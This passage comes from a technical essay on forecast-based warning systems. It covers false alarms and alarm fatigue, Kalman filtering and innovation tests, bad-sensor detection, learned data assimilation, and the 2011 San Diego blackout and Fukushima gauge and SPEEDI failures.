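The arithmetic applies only if someone responds to every warning. In the example, a warning comes about every two days and a true one every six or seven weeks. If true warnings arrive at random, there is a 40% chance that the next 20 warnings will all be false. After such a run, an operator has good reason to doubt the model, even if it is working as designed.

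*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds people's reaction to false alarms to the cost-loss rule. In its model, the share of warnings that people act on is the warning threshold raised to a power *λ*, which represents impatience with false alarms. With *λ* at 0.2, people act on about 40% of warnings when the threshold is 1% and about 79% when it is 30%. When the cost-loss ratio is 1% and confident forecasts are fairly common, the best threshold is about 30%, which more than halves the expected cost compared with warning at 1%.

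This is a strong argument against relying on the cost-loss ratio alone, but the figures come from an assumed curve, not from observing people. Roulston and Smith say the real relationship is poorly understood. In their model, raising the threshold saves much less, under 5%, when confident forecasts are rare and people are very impatient. Many safety-critical systems probably face these conditions, and they may benefit more from better information in each warning than from fewer warnings.

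Frequent false alarms desensitise hospital staff, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false and intensive care nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of alarms call for any intervention. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse described silencing a repeated alarm without checking the patient. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden drop in blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites an FDA count of 566 alarm-related deaths.

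These figures show that the alarm load is heavy and that staff miss real emergencies, but not how quickly responses decline as the share of false alarms rises. A designer therefore can't use them to choose a safe positive predictive value. The only reliable way to measure that decline is to record how often and how fast operators on the site respond.

### Limits on alarm load

The process industries set limits on the number of alarms, whether true or false. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, reproduces definitions from the main American standard, ISA-18.2, and a British guide. An alarm must indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. An alarm flood is typically defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

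The control-system maker Emerson lists typical targets for one operator:

| Measure | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | below 288 | above 432 |
| Alarms per ten minutes, on average | 1–2 | above 3 |
| Share of time in flood | below 1% | above 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | about 5% | above 15% |

According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, even ten alarms in ten minutes is manageable only briefly and only if each alarm is simple, yet rates in the hundreds, lasting for hours, are common. By these standards, a nurse with two intensive-care patients may get far too many alarms every day.

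A single advisory model uses very little of this allowance. The one in the example gives a warning every two days. A hundred such models would add about 50 warnings a day, a sixth of the daily target, and they would tend to go off together when something disturbed the whole plant. The limits apply to the operator's total, so each new model's warnings count together with the existing alarms. Meeting the limits also doesn't prevent loss of trust, because a model can give far fewer than 288 warnings a day and still have 96% of them be wrong.

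An alarm by definition calls for an action, so a forecast should trigger an audible warning only if someone can name that action. Otherwise, it belongs on a trend display, where the operator can consult it.

### Lead time against false alarms

Earlier warnings are usually less certain. In Rellum and colleagues' surgical data, raising the plain blood pressure alarm's threshold gave longer notice, but a larger share of its alarms were false.

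We can use the cost-loss rule to judge whether that exchange is worthwhile, because lead time also changes *C* and *L*. Suppose that opening a dam's gates wastes $10,000 of water. Opening them six hours before a flood would avoid $500,000 of damage, but opening them one hour before would avoid only $100,000. The threshold is 2% at six hours and 10% at one hour. If the six-hour forecast gives a 5% chance of a flood, opening the gates at that point gains an average of $15,000 (0.05 × $500,000 − $10,000).

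The operator could also wait for a better forecast. Even if the one-hour forecast were perfect, waiting would gain only 0.05 × ($100,000 − $10,000), or $4,500, so acting early is better. But if late action could still avoid $400,000, waiting for a perfect forecast would gain $19,500 and be the better choice. A designer should therefore ask how much protection the operator loses by waiting before asking how much lead time the model can provide.

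### Graded warnings

Most operators can choose among several responses, and a cheap response justifies a warning at a lower probability. Suppose a failure would cost $100,000. An inspection costs $1,000 and avoids $40,000 of that loss on average, while a shutdown costs $20,000 and avoids all of it. The inspection is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 1,000/40,000, or 2.5%.

The shutdown should be compared with the inspection. It costs $19,000 more and avoids $60,000 more, so the threshold is 19,000/60,000, or about 32%. Dividing the shutdown's total cost of $20,000 by the $100,000 it avoids would give 20%, and the operator would then shut down the plant at probabilities between 20% and 32%, where an inspection has the lower expected cost.

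Grades like these suit rare events. Operators can more easily take a 4% warning seriously if it calls for a short inspection than if it looks identical to an emergency. Each grade should correspond to a different action, since two grades with the same response only distract operators. Designers also have to keep the top grade rare, in line with the 5% target for high-priority alarms.

Showing the probability also lets users choose their own thresholds, and Richardson calculated that users with different costs gain more when they can do so. Roulston and Smith point out that anyone who issues a plain yes-or-no warning has already made assumptions about the user's costs and patience. But a control room operator in the middle of an upset has no time to work out cost ratios, so the plant's engineers should do that beforehand. The screen can then show the recommended action with the probability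 next to it.

### Persistence rules

A probability that hovers around the threshold can set off the same warning repeatedly. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists deadbands and debounce timers among the standard remedies. A deadband uses two thresholds, so a warning might start at 5% and clear only when the risk falls below 3%. A debounce timer delays the warning until the risk has stayed high for a set time, as the 40-second rule does for blood pressure alerts.

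The timer filters out brief false peaks, but it also delays true warnings. A five-minute wait matters little if the model gives several hours' notice, but it would use up almost half of a 12-minute lead time. It would also prevent any warning before an event that develops in under five minutes. Because a fixed wait treats a 6% risk the same as a 60% risk, a designer can apply the wait to moderate risks and warn immediately of very high ones.

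If a persistence rule greatly improves a model's warnings, the model is probably making poor use of its recent history. A builder could feed the model its last few minutes of outputs and recalibrate, so that a brief spike produces a lower probability than a sustained rise. With either method, the figures given to operators should describe the warnings they hear, after any delay or deadband.

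## Combining a forecast with sensor readings

Suppose a gauge shows a reactor at 86 degrees and a model forecasts 104 degrees in 20 minutes. Both may be right, because the reading is the temperature now and the forecast is the temperature later. The software should compare the reading with the model's nowcast, which is its estimate of the current temperature, rather than average the reading with the forecast. It should then correct the nowcast and run the model forward from the corrected value.

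A normal gauge reading doesn't refute a forecast of trouble, because the trouble may not have reached the gauge yet. But a mismatch between the gauge reading and the nowcast (the model's estimate of current conditions) casts doubt on the forecast, because the forecast starts from the nowcast.

Weather services call this procedure data assimilation. *CASCADE* (2026) describes it as a two-step cycle in which the model runs forward from the last corrected state, then new observations correct the result.

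### How much weight the reading gets

In the reactor example, let the nowcast be 92 degrees with a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 4, and let the sensor's standard error be 2. The innovation is the reading minus the nowcast, here −6 degrees. The software moves the estimate a fraction *K* of the way from the nowcast *m* to the reading *z*:

$$\hat{x} = m + K\,(z-m)$$

With *K* at 0 the sensor counts for nothing, and with *K* at 1 the model counts for nothing. To find the best value in between, write *P* for the variance of the model's error (its standard error squared) and *R* for the variance of the sensor's. The error in the estimate is (1 − *K*) times the model's error plus *K* times the sensor's. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the estimate's variance is

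$$V = (1-K)^2P + K^2R$$

This is smallest where its slope with respect to *K* is zero, which means −2(1 − *K*)*P* + 2*KR* = 0. Solving for *K* and substituting it back gives

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad V = \frac{PR}{P+R}$$

The sensor's weight, *K*, is the model's error variance, *P*, divided by the sum of *P* and the sensor's error variance, *R*. In the example, *P* is 16 and *R* is 4, so *K* is 0.8. The combined estimate is 92 − 0.8 × 6 = 87.2 degrees, with a variance of 3.2. Its standard error is 1.8 degrees, compared with 2 for the sensor alone and 4 for the model alone.

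Engineers call *K* the Kalman gain, after Rudolf Kalman, who published the method in 1960. According to Aerospace America, NASA researchers quickly adopted it to guide astronauts to the Moon and back. The full Kalman filter replaces the variances with matrices and corrects many quantities together. A temperature reading can then also correct the estimate of an unmeasured concentration, if the filter has the right figures for how errors in the two are related.

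Now suppose the model predicts a rise of 12 degrees over the next 20 minutes, with a standard error of 3 for the rise, and the reactor's limit is 100 degrees. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correction changes the forecast as follows:

| Starting point | Forecast | Standard error | Chance of exceeding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected nowcast, 92 | 104 | 5.0 | 79% |
| Corrected estimate, 87.2 | 99.2 | 3.5 | 41% |

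The reading roughly halves the estimated risk, to 41%. That is still far above most thresholds for acting, even though the gauge reads 14 degrees below the limit.

The table also shows why the cycle has to continue. Running the model forward adds the model's error variance, usually written *Q* (here 9), to the variance of the starting estimate, and the next reading reduces the total again.

### Testing the innovation

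The gain is right only if the error figures used to compute it are right. The model's standard error needs to match its real errors, just as a stated probability needs to match observed frequencies. Suppose the builder has set it at 1 when it is really 4. Then *P* is 1, the sensor's weight falls to 0.2, and the estimate is 90.8 degrees with a stated standard error of 0.9. The true variance is 0.8² × 16 + 0.2² × 4 = 10.4, so the true standard error is 3.2. The combined estimate is therefore worse than the sensor reading alone, which has a standard error of 2. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a technical report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studies this gap between a filter's computed variance and its actual one.

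The innovation can reveal the mistake. If the stated variances are right, the innovation has variance *P* + *R*, so the ratio

$$\text{normalised innovation squared} = \frac{(z-m)^2}{P+R}$$

averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With the correct standard error of 4, the ratio is 36/20 = 1.8, which is unremarkable. With the wrong one it is 36/5 = 7.2, a value that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. *Benchmarking EMlog Calibration for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2026) uses the ratio to check that filters estimating a boat's speed haven't become overconfident.

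A high ratio may mean that the model's stated error is too small, that the sensor is faulty, or that the difference is a rare chance event. Repeated readings help to separate these explanations. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026) distinguishes rejecting a single outlying reading from averaging the ratio over a time window, which tests the filter itself. For 20 independent innovations, a sound filter's average should fall between about 0.5 and 1.7 in 95% of windows. The overconfident reactor model would average about 4. An average well below 0.5 would mean that the stated errors are too large.

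The signs of the innovations matter too. If the reading is below the nowcast 15 times in a row, the model or the sensor almost certainly has a bias, even if every ratio is under the limit. Without a bias, 15 independent innovations would all fall on the same side only about once in 16,000 tries.

*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that averaging the ratio after discarding outliers can be misleading. Many systems ignore any reading whose ratio is over the limit, which leaves only the readings that agree with the model. In the overconfident reactor model, a limit of 3.84 would discard about a third of the readings. The rest would have an average ratio of 1.1, which looks nearly perfect, although the average over all readings is 4. A builder should therefore compute the average before discarding any readings and track the share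 that the limit removes.

### Filter divergence

A stated error that is too small does more harm over time. Each reading reduces the stated variance, which reduces the gain, so the next reading gets less weight. Eventually the readings have almost no effect, and the estimate follows the model even when the model is wrong, while the stated error stays small. Engineers call this filter divergence.

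Smith, Schmidt and McGee (1962), in *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation*, worked out how a spacecraft travelling around the Moon could estimate its own position and velocity. McGee and Schmidt (1985), in *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool*, date the first publicly known application of the Kalman filter to that period at NASA's Ames Research Center. Engineers using the filter to determine orbits soon ran into divergence, and Jazwinski (1969), in *Adaptive filtering*, proposed a way to prevent it. Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, described divergence as perhaps the filter's greatest drawback.

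Hagar's example is one spacecraft closing in on another while a radar measures the closing speed. The filter's model assumes that this speed is constant. After *k* readings, the gain is

$$K_k = \frac{1}{k + R/P_0}$$

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the variance of the initial estimate. After 100 readings, each new one therefore has a weight of about 1% or less. But the laws of orbital motion change the closing speed unless the approach is exactly along the target's local horizontal, and the change accelerates. The estimate settles near a fixed value, the true speed moves away from it, and the computed variance goes to zero.

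The same thing can happen in the reactor. Suppose the model assumes a constant temperature, the sensor's standard error is still 2 degrees, and the estimate is in effect the average of all the readings so far. The temperature is steady for 100 readings and then climbs by 0.1 degrees per reading. Fifty readings later the reactor is 5 degrees hotter, but the estimate has risen by less than one degree, with a stated standard error of 0.16 degrees. The normalised innovation squared would by then average more than 5, so the test would reveal the problem to anyone monitoring it, but an operator who saw only the estimate would see an almost flat line.

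The usual remedy is to assume that the model adds some error, with variance *Q*, at each step, which keeps the gain from shrinking to zero. Hagar's formula gives a final gain of about 0.1 when *Q* is 1% of *R* and about 0.62 when *Q* equals *R*. With the smaller *Q*, the reactor estimate would lag the true temperature by about one degree instead of more than four. But Hagar warns that a constant *Q* only delays divergence if the model's error grows without limit, as it does for the two spacecraft.

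Other remedies in Hagar's survey give old readings less weight, drop them after a while, or estimate *Q* from the innovations as they arrive. *CAR-EnKF* (2026) also adapts to the innovations, raising the innovation variance when they are larger than predicted.

A builder who has to guess the variances can get some guidance from a theorem that Hagar reproduces. If the stated values of *P*<sub>0</sub>, *Q* and *R* are all at least as large as the true ones, and the equations are otherwise right, the actual error variance never exceeds the computed one. Overstating the errors is therefore safer than understating them, but it makes the estimate less accurate than the right values would, and the innovation test slower to react.

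A filter can also recover from a large error and leave no obvious trace. In *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026), a position-tracking filter was off by about a kilometre during a simulated disturbance, then returned to within a metre of the true position. None of its diagnostics showed a lasting sign of the error. Even in the undisturbed run, its innovations regularly exceeded the 95% limit while its reported uncertainty stayed tiny. Engineers who want to find such episodes afterwards need to store the innovations along with the estimates.

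### Correct readings that fail the test

The innovation test is also a common way to catch bad sensors. The software rejects any reading that lies too far from the nowcast. This assumes the nowcast is about right. When the nowcast is wrong, the software throws away the readings that could have corrected it.

This happened during two storms that struck France in December 1999. The first, Lothar, crossed the north of the country on 26 December, and at Rouen the air pressure dropped by almost 26 millibars in three hours. *Three extreme storms over Europe in December 1999* (Ulbrich, Fink and colleagues, 2001) reports that ECMWF's automatic checks rejected several observations of extreme pressure changes and winds, including those at Rouen, even though the instruments were right.

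The second storm, Martin, arrived a day later. In *The Operational 4D-Var Data Assimilation System of Meteo-France*, Geleyn, Banciu and colleagues traced part of the French weather service's trouble with this storm to the same kind of check. The storm was small, so when the model put its centre slightly in the wrong place, the nowcast pressures differed greatly from the measured ones. The software then rejected crucial observations, which left the storm too weak and out of position in the corrected state.

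Geleyn and colleagues reran the case with 4D-Var, a method that fits the model to the whole sequence of observations over a period instead of treating them as if they were all made at once. This greatly improved the forecast for the second storm. The old and new methods did equally well on the first storm, so 4D-Var helped only when the model had begun to go wrong.

When a reading differs widely from the forecast, the software should therefore run a second check before rejecting it. If only one barometer in an area shows a sudden fall, it is probably faulty, but if five neighbouring barometers show it, the nowcast is probably wrong. The software should also raise a separate alarm when the rejection rate rises across many sensors. ECMWF has had automatic warnings since 2008 for sudden changes in the quality or availability of the data it assimilates. It later added a check for blacklisted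 instruments that have become reliable again, since they could otherwise stay excluded for years.

### Finding a bad meter on the grid

In a power grid, the readings can check one another because they have to obey the laws of electrical circuits. The state estimator usually looks for the network state *x* that minimises

$$J(x) = \sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the reading of meter *i*, *h*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is what that meter would show if the network were in state *x*, and *σ*<sub>i</sub> is the meter's standard error. Accurate meters thus get more weight, as in the Kalman update.

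For example, a substation might have one line bringing power in and two lines taking it out. One outgoing line has a meter at each end, and the other two lines have one meter each. All four meters have a standard error of 2 megawatts, and losses are negligible. Power in must equal power out, so the program has to estimate only two numbers, the flows on the outgoing lines.

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Best fit (MW) | Residual | Normalised residual |
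|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 100 | 102.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| Outgoing line 1 | 60 | 57.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Outgoing line 2, near end | 52 | 44.8 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Outgoing line 2, far end | 40 | 44.8 | −4.8 | −3.1 |

The value of *J* is 21.6. With four readings and two unknowns, it should exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time, so something is wrong. To find out what, the program divides each residual (the reading minus the fitted value) by its expected standard error. The near-end meter on line 2 stands out. When the program removes that meter's reading and repeats the calculation, the flows come to 60 and 40, and the remaining three readings fit exactly.

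The far-end meter was correct, but its residual in the first fit was almost 5 megawatts because the bad reading had pulled the estimate upwards. When several meters are bad, the largest residual can belong to a good meter.

Identifying the faulty meter also requires enough spare meters. Without the one at the far end, the program would still detect that 100 does not equal 60 plus 52, but all three normalised residuals would be the same size, so it could not identify which meter was wrong. If a quantity has only one meter and no other reading depends on that quantity, the residual is always zero and the program cannot detect even a gross error.

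A high *J* may also come from a mistake in the network model. On 14 August 2003, the day of a major blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario, MISO's state estimator had trouble twice because its network model still included a line that was out of service. The second time, it failed to reach a solution until staff confirmed by telephone that the line had tripped. The measured flows were right, so discarding the readings that didn't match the model would have hidden the real error. MISO had no working contingency analysis for most of that afternoon.

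### Voting and calculated backups

When a measurement is critical, designers often install three sensors and have the computer ignore any that differs from the other two. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* describes this as a long-established practice in aviation, but adds that a majority can be wrong when several sensors have the same problem.

Airspeed is the best-known case. Airliners measure it with pitot tubes, which face into the airflow and sense its pressure. A tube blocked by ice or insects gives a false reading, and ice can block all of an airliner's tubes at once. Flying's *In Search of Lost Airspeed* cites Air France Flight 447, which lost its airspeed data that way before it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

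Suppose each of three tubes fails independently on one flight in 1,000. Two or more will then fail together on about three flights in a million. If ice also blocks all three on one flight in 100,000, the vote will fail because of ice more than three times as often as because of independent failures, and adding a fourth tube of the same design would hardly help.

A different kind of evidence is more useful. In steady level flight, the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight *W*, which gives

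$$V = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho\,S\,C_L}}$$

for the speed *V*, where *ρ* is the air density, *S* the wing area and *C*<sub>L</sub> the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle at which the wing meets the air. A computer that has the weight and a measurement of that angle can therefore calculate the speed without the pitot tubes. Engineers call the result synthetic airspeed. Like any soft sensor, it depends on its inputs, though not very sensitively on the weight. If the weight is 5% too high, the speed comes out about 2.5% too high.

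According to The Points Guy, the Boeing 787 drops a faulty pitot source without notifying the pilots and, if all three sources fail, computes the airspeed from the angle-of-attack sensors. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a similar function that automatically removes a faulty source and calculates a backup speed from other sensors when every pitot tube is wrong. The engines can also supply data for this calculation, since they are less sensitive to debris. *Hybrid Air Data System Architecture* (2024) reports flight tests of another design that combines physical sensors with synthetic estimates.

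Pilots can make a rougher version of this check themselves. Boeing's *767 Operations Manual* (1999) lists a speed that doesn't fit the aircraft's pitch and thrust as one sign of an unreliable airspeed indication.

### When the model and the sensor share an error

The formula for the Kalman gain depends on the model's errors being independent of the sensor's. In practice the model often takes in the very sensor that it is later compared with. If *C* is the covariance of the two errors (a measure of how far they rise and fall together), the best weight for the sensor becomes

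$$K = \frac{P - C}{P + R - 2C}$$

and the innovation's variance is *P* + *R* − 2*C*, which is smaller than before if *C* is positive. Shared errors therefore make the model and the sensor agree better than they should.

Suppose the reactor model passes the sensor's error through to its nowcast and adds an independent error of its own. The variances are still 16 and 4, and *C* equals 4, the variance of the sensor's error. The formula then gives *K* = 12/12 = 1, so the nowcast should get no weight, because it is the sensor reading plus extra noise. Software that assumes independence would still use 0.8 and report a standard error of 1.8, although the true standard error is 2.1. The normalised innovation squared would average 0.6, which would make the model's stated error look too large, if anything.

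If the sensor in this example sticks 6 degrees too low, the nowcast also comes out 6 degrees too low and the innovation doesn't change. As with the soft sensors described earlier, agreement between the nowcast and the sensor adds no evidence that the reading is correct.

An ordinary Kalman filter has a milder form of the problem, since its nowcast depends on the same sensor's earlier readings. This does no harm when the sensor's errors vary randomly from one reading to the next. But if the sensor suddenly starts reading 6 degrees low and stays there, the innovations are large at first and then shrink as the estimate moves towards the false value. If the sensor drifts by a hundredth of a degree per reading, the innovations may never look unusual. The test is therefore much better at detecting a sudden jump than a slow loss of calibration, unless the model has other inputs that keep its estimate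 from following the faulty sensor.

For an important sensor, a builder can compute a second nowcast without using that sensor's current or past readings. Comparing the sensor's reading with this nowcast is informative because a fault in the sensor can't affect both. The second nowcast will be less accurate, so the alarm threshold has to be higher.

In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) test a new way of estimating the state of the atmosphere. They run a six-hour forecast from the estimate and compare it with observations that the estimate had not used. They also compare ECMWF's operational estimate with ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather. They caution that the difference between these two probably understates ERA5's true error, because both use the same input data and have similar components.

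### Learned data assimilation

Machine learning has started to take over the correction step as well as the forecast. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) surveys several approaches. Some steer a generative model of plausible atmospheric states towards the observations. Others, such as GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather, learn to forecast directly from observations, without a separate hand-built correction step.

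HealDA, Gupta and colleagues' system, separates correction from forecasting, so its results show how much the starting state affects a forecast. Its neural network takes in 24 hours of observations, about 10 million numbers, and produces a global state in under a second on one graphics processor. ECMWF's conventional ensemble of starting states takes about an hour on some 1,800 computing nodes. Gupta and colleagues then ran existing weather models from HealDA's states and from ERA5. The forecasts from HealDA's states were less accurate, equivalent to losing up to a day of lead time, but their errors grew no faster than those of the forecasts from ERA5.

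That result fits a simple formula for how an initial error *e*<sub>0</sub> grows over time in a chaotic system:

$$e_t \approx e_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

In the atmosphere, forecast errors roughly double each day, so a starting error 50% larger shortens lead time by about 14 hours, and one twice as large shortens it by a full day. Gupta and colleagues found that HealDA's starting errors were at least 50% larger than the gap between ECMWF's two estimates, and that its forecasts lost 12 to 24 hours of lead time. In any system where errors grow this way, a more accurate nowcast extends lead time, just as a better forecasting model does.

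HealDA also shows what the Kalman cycle contributes. It uses only the current window of observations, without an earlier forecast. When the data lacked some satellite instruments for weeks at a time, most of its errors rose by 5–10%, and some pressure-related fields became more erratic. A conventional system would carry information forward from before the gap. Gupta and colleagues tried feeding an earlier forecast into HealDA, but the starting states improved by only about 10%, so they left it out.

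A learned forecasting model can also do badly from a starting state that is accurate but unlike its training data. Most such weather models were trained on ERA5, which is released about five days late, so live forecasts have to start from other estimates with different characteristics and errors. Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, adjust the starting state without changing the model. Their program alters the state from six hours before the nominal start time, runs the model forward, and compares the result with observations at the start time and six hours after it. It repeats this until the model's results fit the observations better.

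In tests on five weather models, with 24 start dates in 2023, the method removed much of the short-range loss of accuracy. But it used observations from six hours after the nominal start, which a live forecast would have to wait for. Seo and colleagues say their test measures how far the mismatch can be reduced, rather than comparing systems with equal delays.

They also gave the program artificial temperatures over the Tibetan Plateau, shifted by up to 5 degrees either way. The adjusted state moved in the same direction and roughly in proportion, which shows that the program responds to observations instead of reproducing a standard answer. It also suggests that a group of biased sensors would pull the state the wrong way, so learned assimilation still needs a separate check for bad data.

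Such a check is harder to build when the learned system gives no error variance. In *CASCADE*, a neural network learns the gain directly from data, and HealDA produces a single best estimate. Without *P*, there is nothing to divide the squared innovation by. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) addresses this by keeping the Kalman filter's structure and learning corrections to its covariances, then tests whether the innovation ratio remains reliable enough to reject faulty readings. A builder who already has a learned model can instead record its innovations over a few months, using sensors known to be sound, and divide by their variance. That variance should be measured in conditions like the present ones, since a model that is accurate to one degree in steady running may be off by five during a start-up.

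## Cases in which the forecast was ahead of the sensors

An accurate forecast is useful only if someone sees it and acts on it in time. Before a 2011 blackout in the American Southwest, software had identified a weak point in the grid that no meter showed. During the Fukushima nuclear accident the same year, a fallout model predicted where the wind would carry radioactive material hours before anyone measured it there. The people in charge made almost no use of either forecast. A flood in Queensland, also in 2011, led to a long court dispute over whether dam engineers should have acted on forecast rain. Dam operators in California have since added forecasts to their release rules.

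### The blackout of 8 September 2011

Imperial Irrigation District supplies electricity to a desert region of southeastern California. On 8 September 2011 the temperature there reached 115°F (46°C), and demand was near its peak. Two transformers at the district's Coachella Valley substation each carried about 125 megavolt-amperes, or 83% of their normal limit of 150. The main transmission lines in the area were also within their limits, so the meter readings showed no problem.

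The district's contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each piece of equipment in turn, showed that if one transformer failed, the other would take on so much load that a protective relay would disconnect it. The forecast load was about 139% of the normal limit, and the relay was set at 127%. This result was available 44 minutes before the first line tripped, according to *Sequence of Events* (2012), a timeline from FERC, the US energy regulator.

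At 15:27 a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating equipment on a 500-kilovolt line that carried power towards San Diego. The line tripped, and its power took other paths. The load on both Coachella Valley transformers jumped to 130%, and their relays disconnected them within 40 seconds. A third transformer lasted about four minutes longer, but only because its relay was set to 207% instead of the intended 120%. Eleven minutes after the line tripped, about 2.7 million customers were without power across all of San Diego and parts of Arizona and Baja California.

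The software had simulated the loss of a transformer, but the blackout began with the loss of a line in a neighbouring utility's network, which the district's model represented only crudely. Still, the remedy for both was to start local generators and take load off the transformers in advance. To survive the simulated loss, the transformers would have to have been loaded to about 76% of their limit beforehand instead of 83%. The loss of the line added 47 percentage points to each, so from 76% they would have reached about 123%, just below the relay setting. This is a rough estimate, because extra generation would also have changed how the power flowed. Investigators concluded that acting on the simulation's result might have saved both transformers.

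### Why nobody acted

The operator on duty never saw the result. The software displayed predicted overloads in colour on a page that someone had to open, with no sound or pop-up.

The operator might not have acted anyway. The software had shown a similar overload on several days that summer, and the district's practice was to wait until one transformer failed and then start generators to relieve the other. On most days this would have left just enough time. Investigators found two days, including 8 September, when the second transformer would have tripped before the generators could help. The earlier results applied only if a transformer failed, so days without a failure did not make them false alarms. But those days may have made the plan look safer than it was.

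The relay setting also left very little margin above the transformers' emergency rating, which was 110% of the normal limit. The relays would act soon after the load passed 127%, though operators might have assumed that they had time to respond once it reached 110%.

Two neighbouring control rooms had no working contingency analysis. Arizona Public Service, which operated the line, did not yet have its software working and relied on a manual of earlier studies, none of which combined the loss of this line with that day's generator outages. Another operator had lost its analysis when its state estimator stopped finding solutions, and had told nobody. Three seconds after the line tripped, the load on the Coachella Valley transformers exceeded the range their meters could record.

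Investigators recommended that operators check whether their plans leave enough time to act before relays trip, and that they restore within 30 minutes the grid's ability to survive another loss. They also called for more live data from neighbouring networks and prompt notice when a control room loses its analysis. The district now requires operators to keep the results on screen, and after the blackout it began work on an audible alarm. If warnings are graded as described earlier, the loudest alarm should be for overloads that would trip a relay before anyone could respond. An alarm for every predicted overload would have sounded on many days when the existing plan was good enough.

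### How Fukushima's water gauges went wrong

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors lost their cooling. Operators needed to know the water level in each reactor to judge whether the fuel was still covered, but the gauges read metres too high. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the government inquiry known as the Investigation Committee, explains how this happened.

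Each gauge compared the pressure under two columns of water. One column was the water in the reactor. The other, called the reference leg, was a pipe outside the reactor vessel that was supposed to stay full. If *H* is the height of the full reference leg, *h* the reactor's water level, *ρ* the density of water and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, then, ignoring differences in density,

$$\Delta p = \rho g\,(H-h), \qquad h = H - \frac{\Delta p}{\rho g}$$

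When the reactor and its surroundings overheated, water in the reference leg could boil away. If the leg lost a metre of water, the pressure difference shrank by about 10 kilopascals, and the level gauge, which was calibrated for a full leg, read a metre too high. This fault ruined the level reading but did little harm to the reactor pressure gauges, which used the same leg, because their maximum error was 90 to 97 kilopascals, less than one atmosphere.

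Once the water in the reactor dropped below the gauge's lower connection, just beneath the fuel, the reading no longer depended on the level at all. If water also boiled out of both pipes as far back as the cool containment wall, the reading stopped moving. The committee calculated where each gauge would then get stuck and compared this with the records:

| Gauge | Calculated stuck reading, below top of fuel | Recorded reading, below top of fuel |
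|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, both gauges | 1.85 m | 1.70 m |
| Unit 3, gauge A | 1.74 m | 1.80–1.85 m |
| Unit 3, gauge B | 2.22 m | 2.20–2.30 m |

The fuel in Unit 1 was 3 metres long, so a reading of 1.7 metres below its top suggested that 1.3 metres of fuel was still under water. The two gauges agreed because they had the same fault. In May, after recalibrating them, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), realised that the fuel might have been completely uncovered. According to Power Magazine's *TEPCO*, most of it had melted about 15 hours after the earthquake.

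As at Texas City, comparing the gauge readings with the flow of water could have raised doubts much sooner. A reading that stays almost flat for hours or days, whether or not pumps are adding water, is probably not measuring the level. This check would have shown that the gauges were unreliable, but it would not have given the actual water level.

### A fallout forecast without a release figure

Two computer systems were meant to help in such an emergency. The Emergency Response Support System (ERSS) was to use live reactor data to forecast how the accident would progress and how much radioactive material it would release. SPEEDI was to combine the release estimate with weather and terrain data to forecast radiation doses around the plant.

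ERSS never received the reactor data. In *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, the committee traces the failure to a device that relayed the data, which was in a building without an emergency generator. The device was also not connected to its backup battery, because a cable had been too short when TEPCO installed it in November 2010 and nobody had finished the job. The battery might have lasted only two hours, and the government's data line failed about two hours after the earthquake anyway. As a result, there was no forecast of core damage from live data to compare with the faulty gauges. Simulations of the reactors published after the accident did not fully match the committee's findings, and the committee attributes the differences to simplified models and uncertain assumptions.

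SPEEDI's operators ran it anyway, assuming that the plant released one becquerel an hour, a tiny amount. Each hourly map could therefore show where the plume would go and where doses would be relatively high, but not how high. For a steady release *Q*, the dose rate at place *A* is

$$D_A = Q\,d_A$$

where *d*<sub>A</sub> is the model's result for a release of one unit. The ratio between two places doesn't depend on *Q*. If the model gives a village twice the dose rate of a monitoring post, and the post measures 100 microsieverts an hour, the forecast for the village is 200. A few readings can therefore turn a map of relative doses into an estimate of real ones, although a changing release makes the calculation harder.

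The committee compared the maps with the government's orders:

| Order | Time | Where SPEEDI predicted the plume would go |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate within 3 km | 11 March, 21:23 | Out to sea until 5:00 |
| Evacuate within 10 km | 12 March, 5:44 | Out to sea until noon, then south, west and north |
| Evacuate within 20 km | 12 March, 18:25 | North at first, then mostly out to sea |
| Stay indoors, 20–30 km | 15 March, 11:00 | Southwest, then west to northwest from 13:00 to 2:00 |

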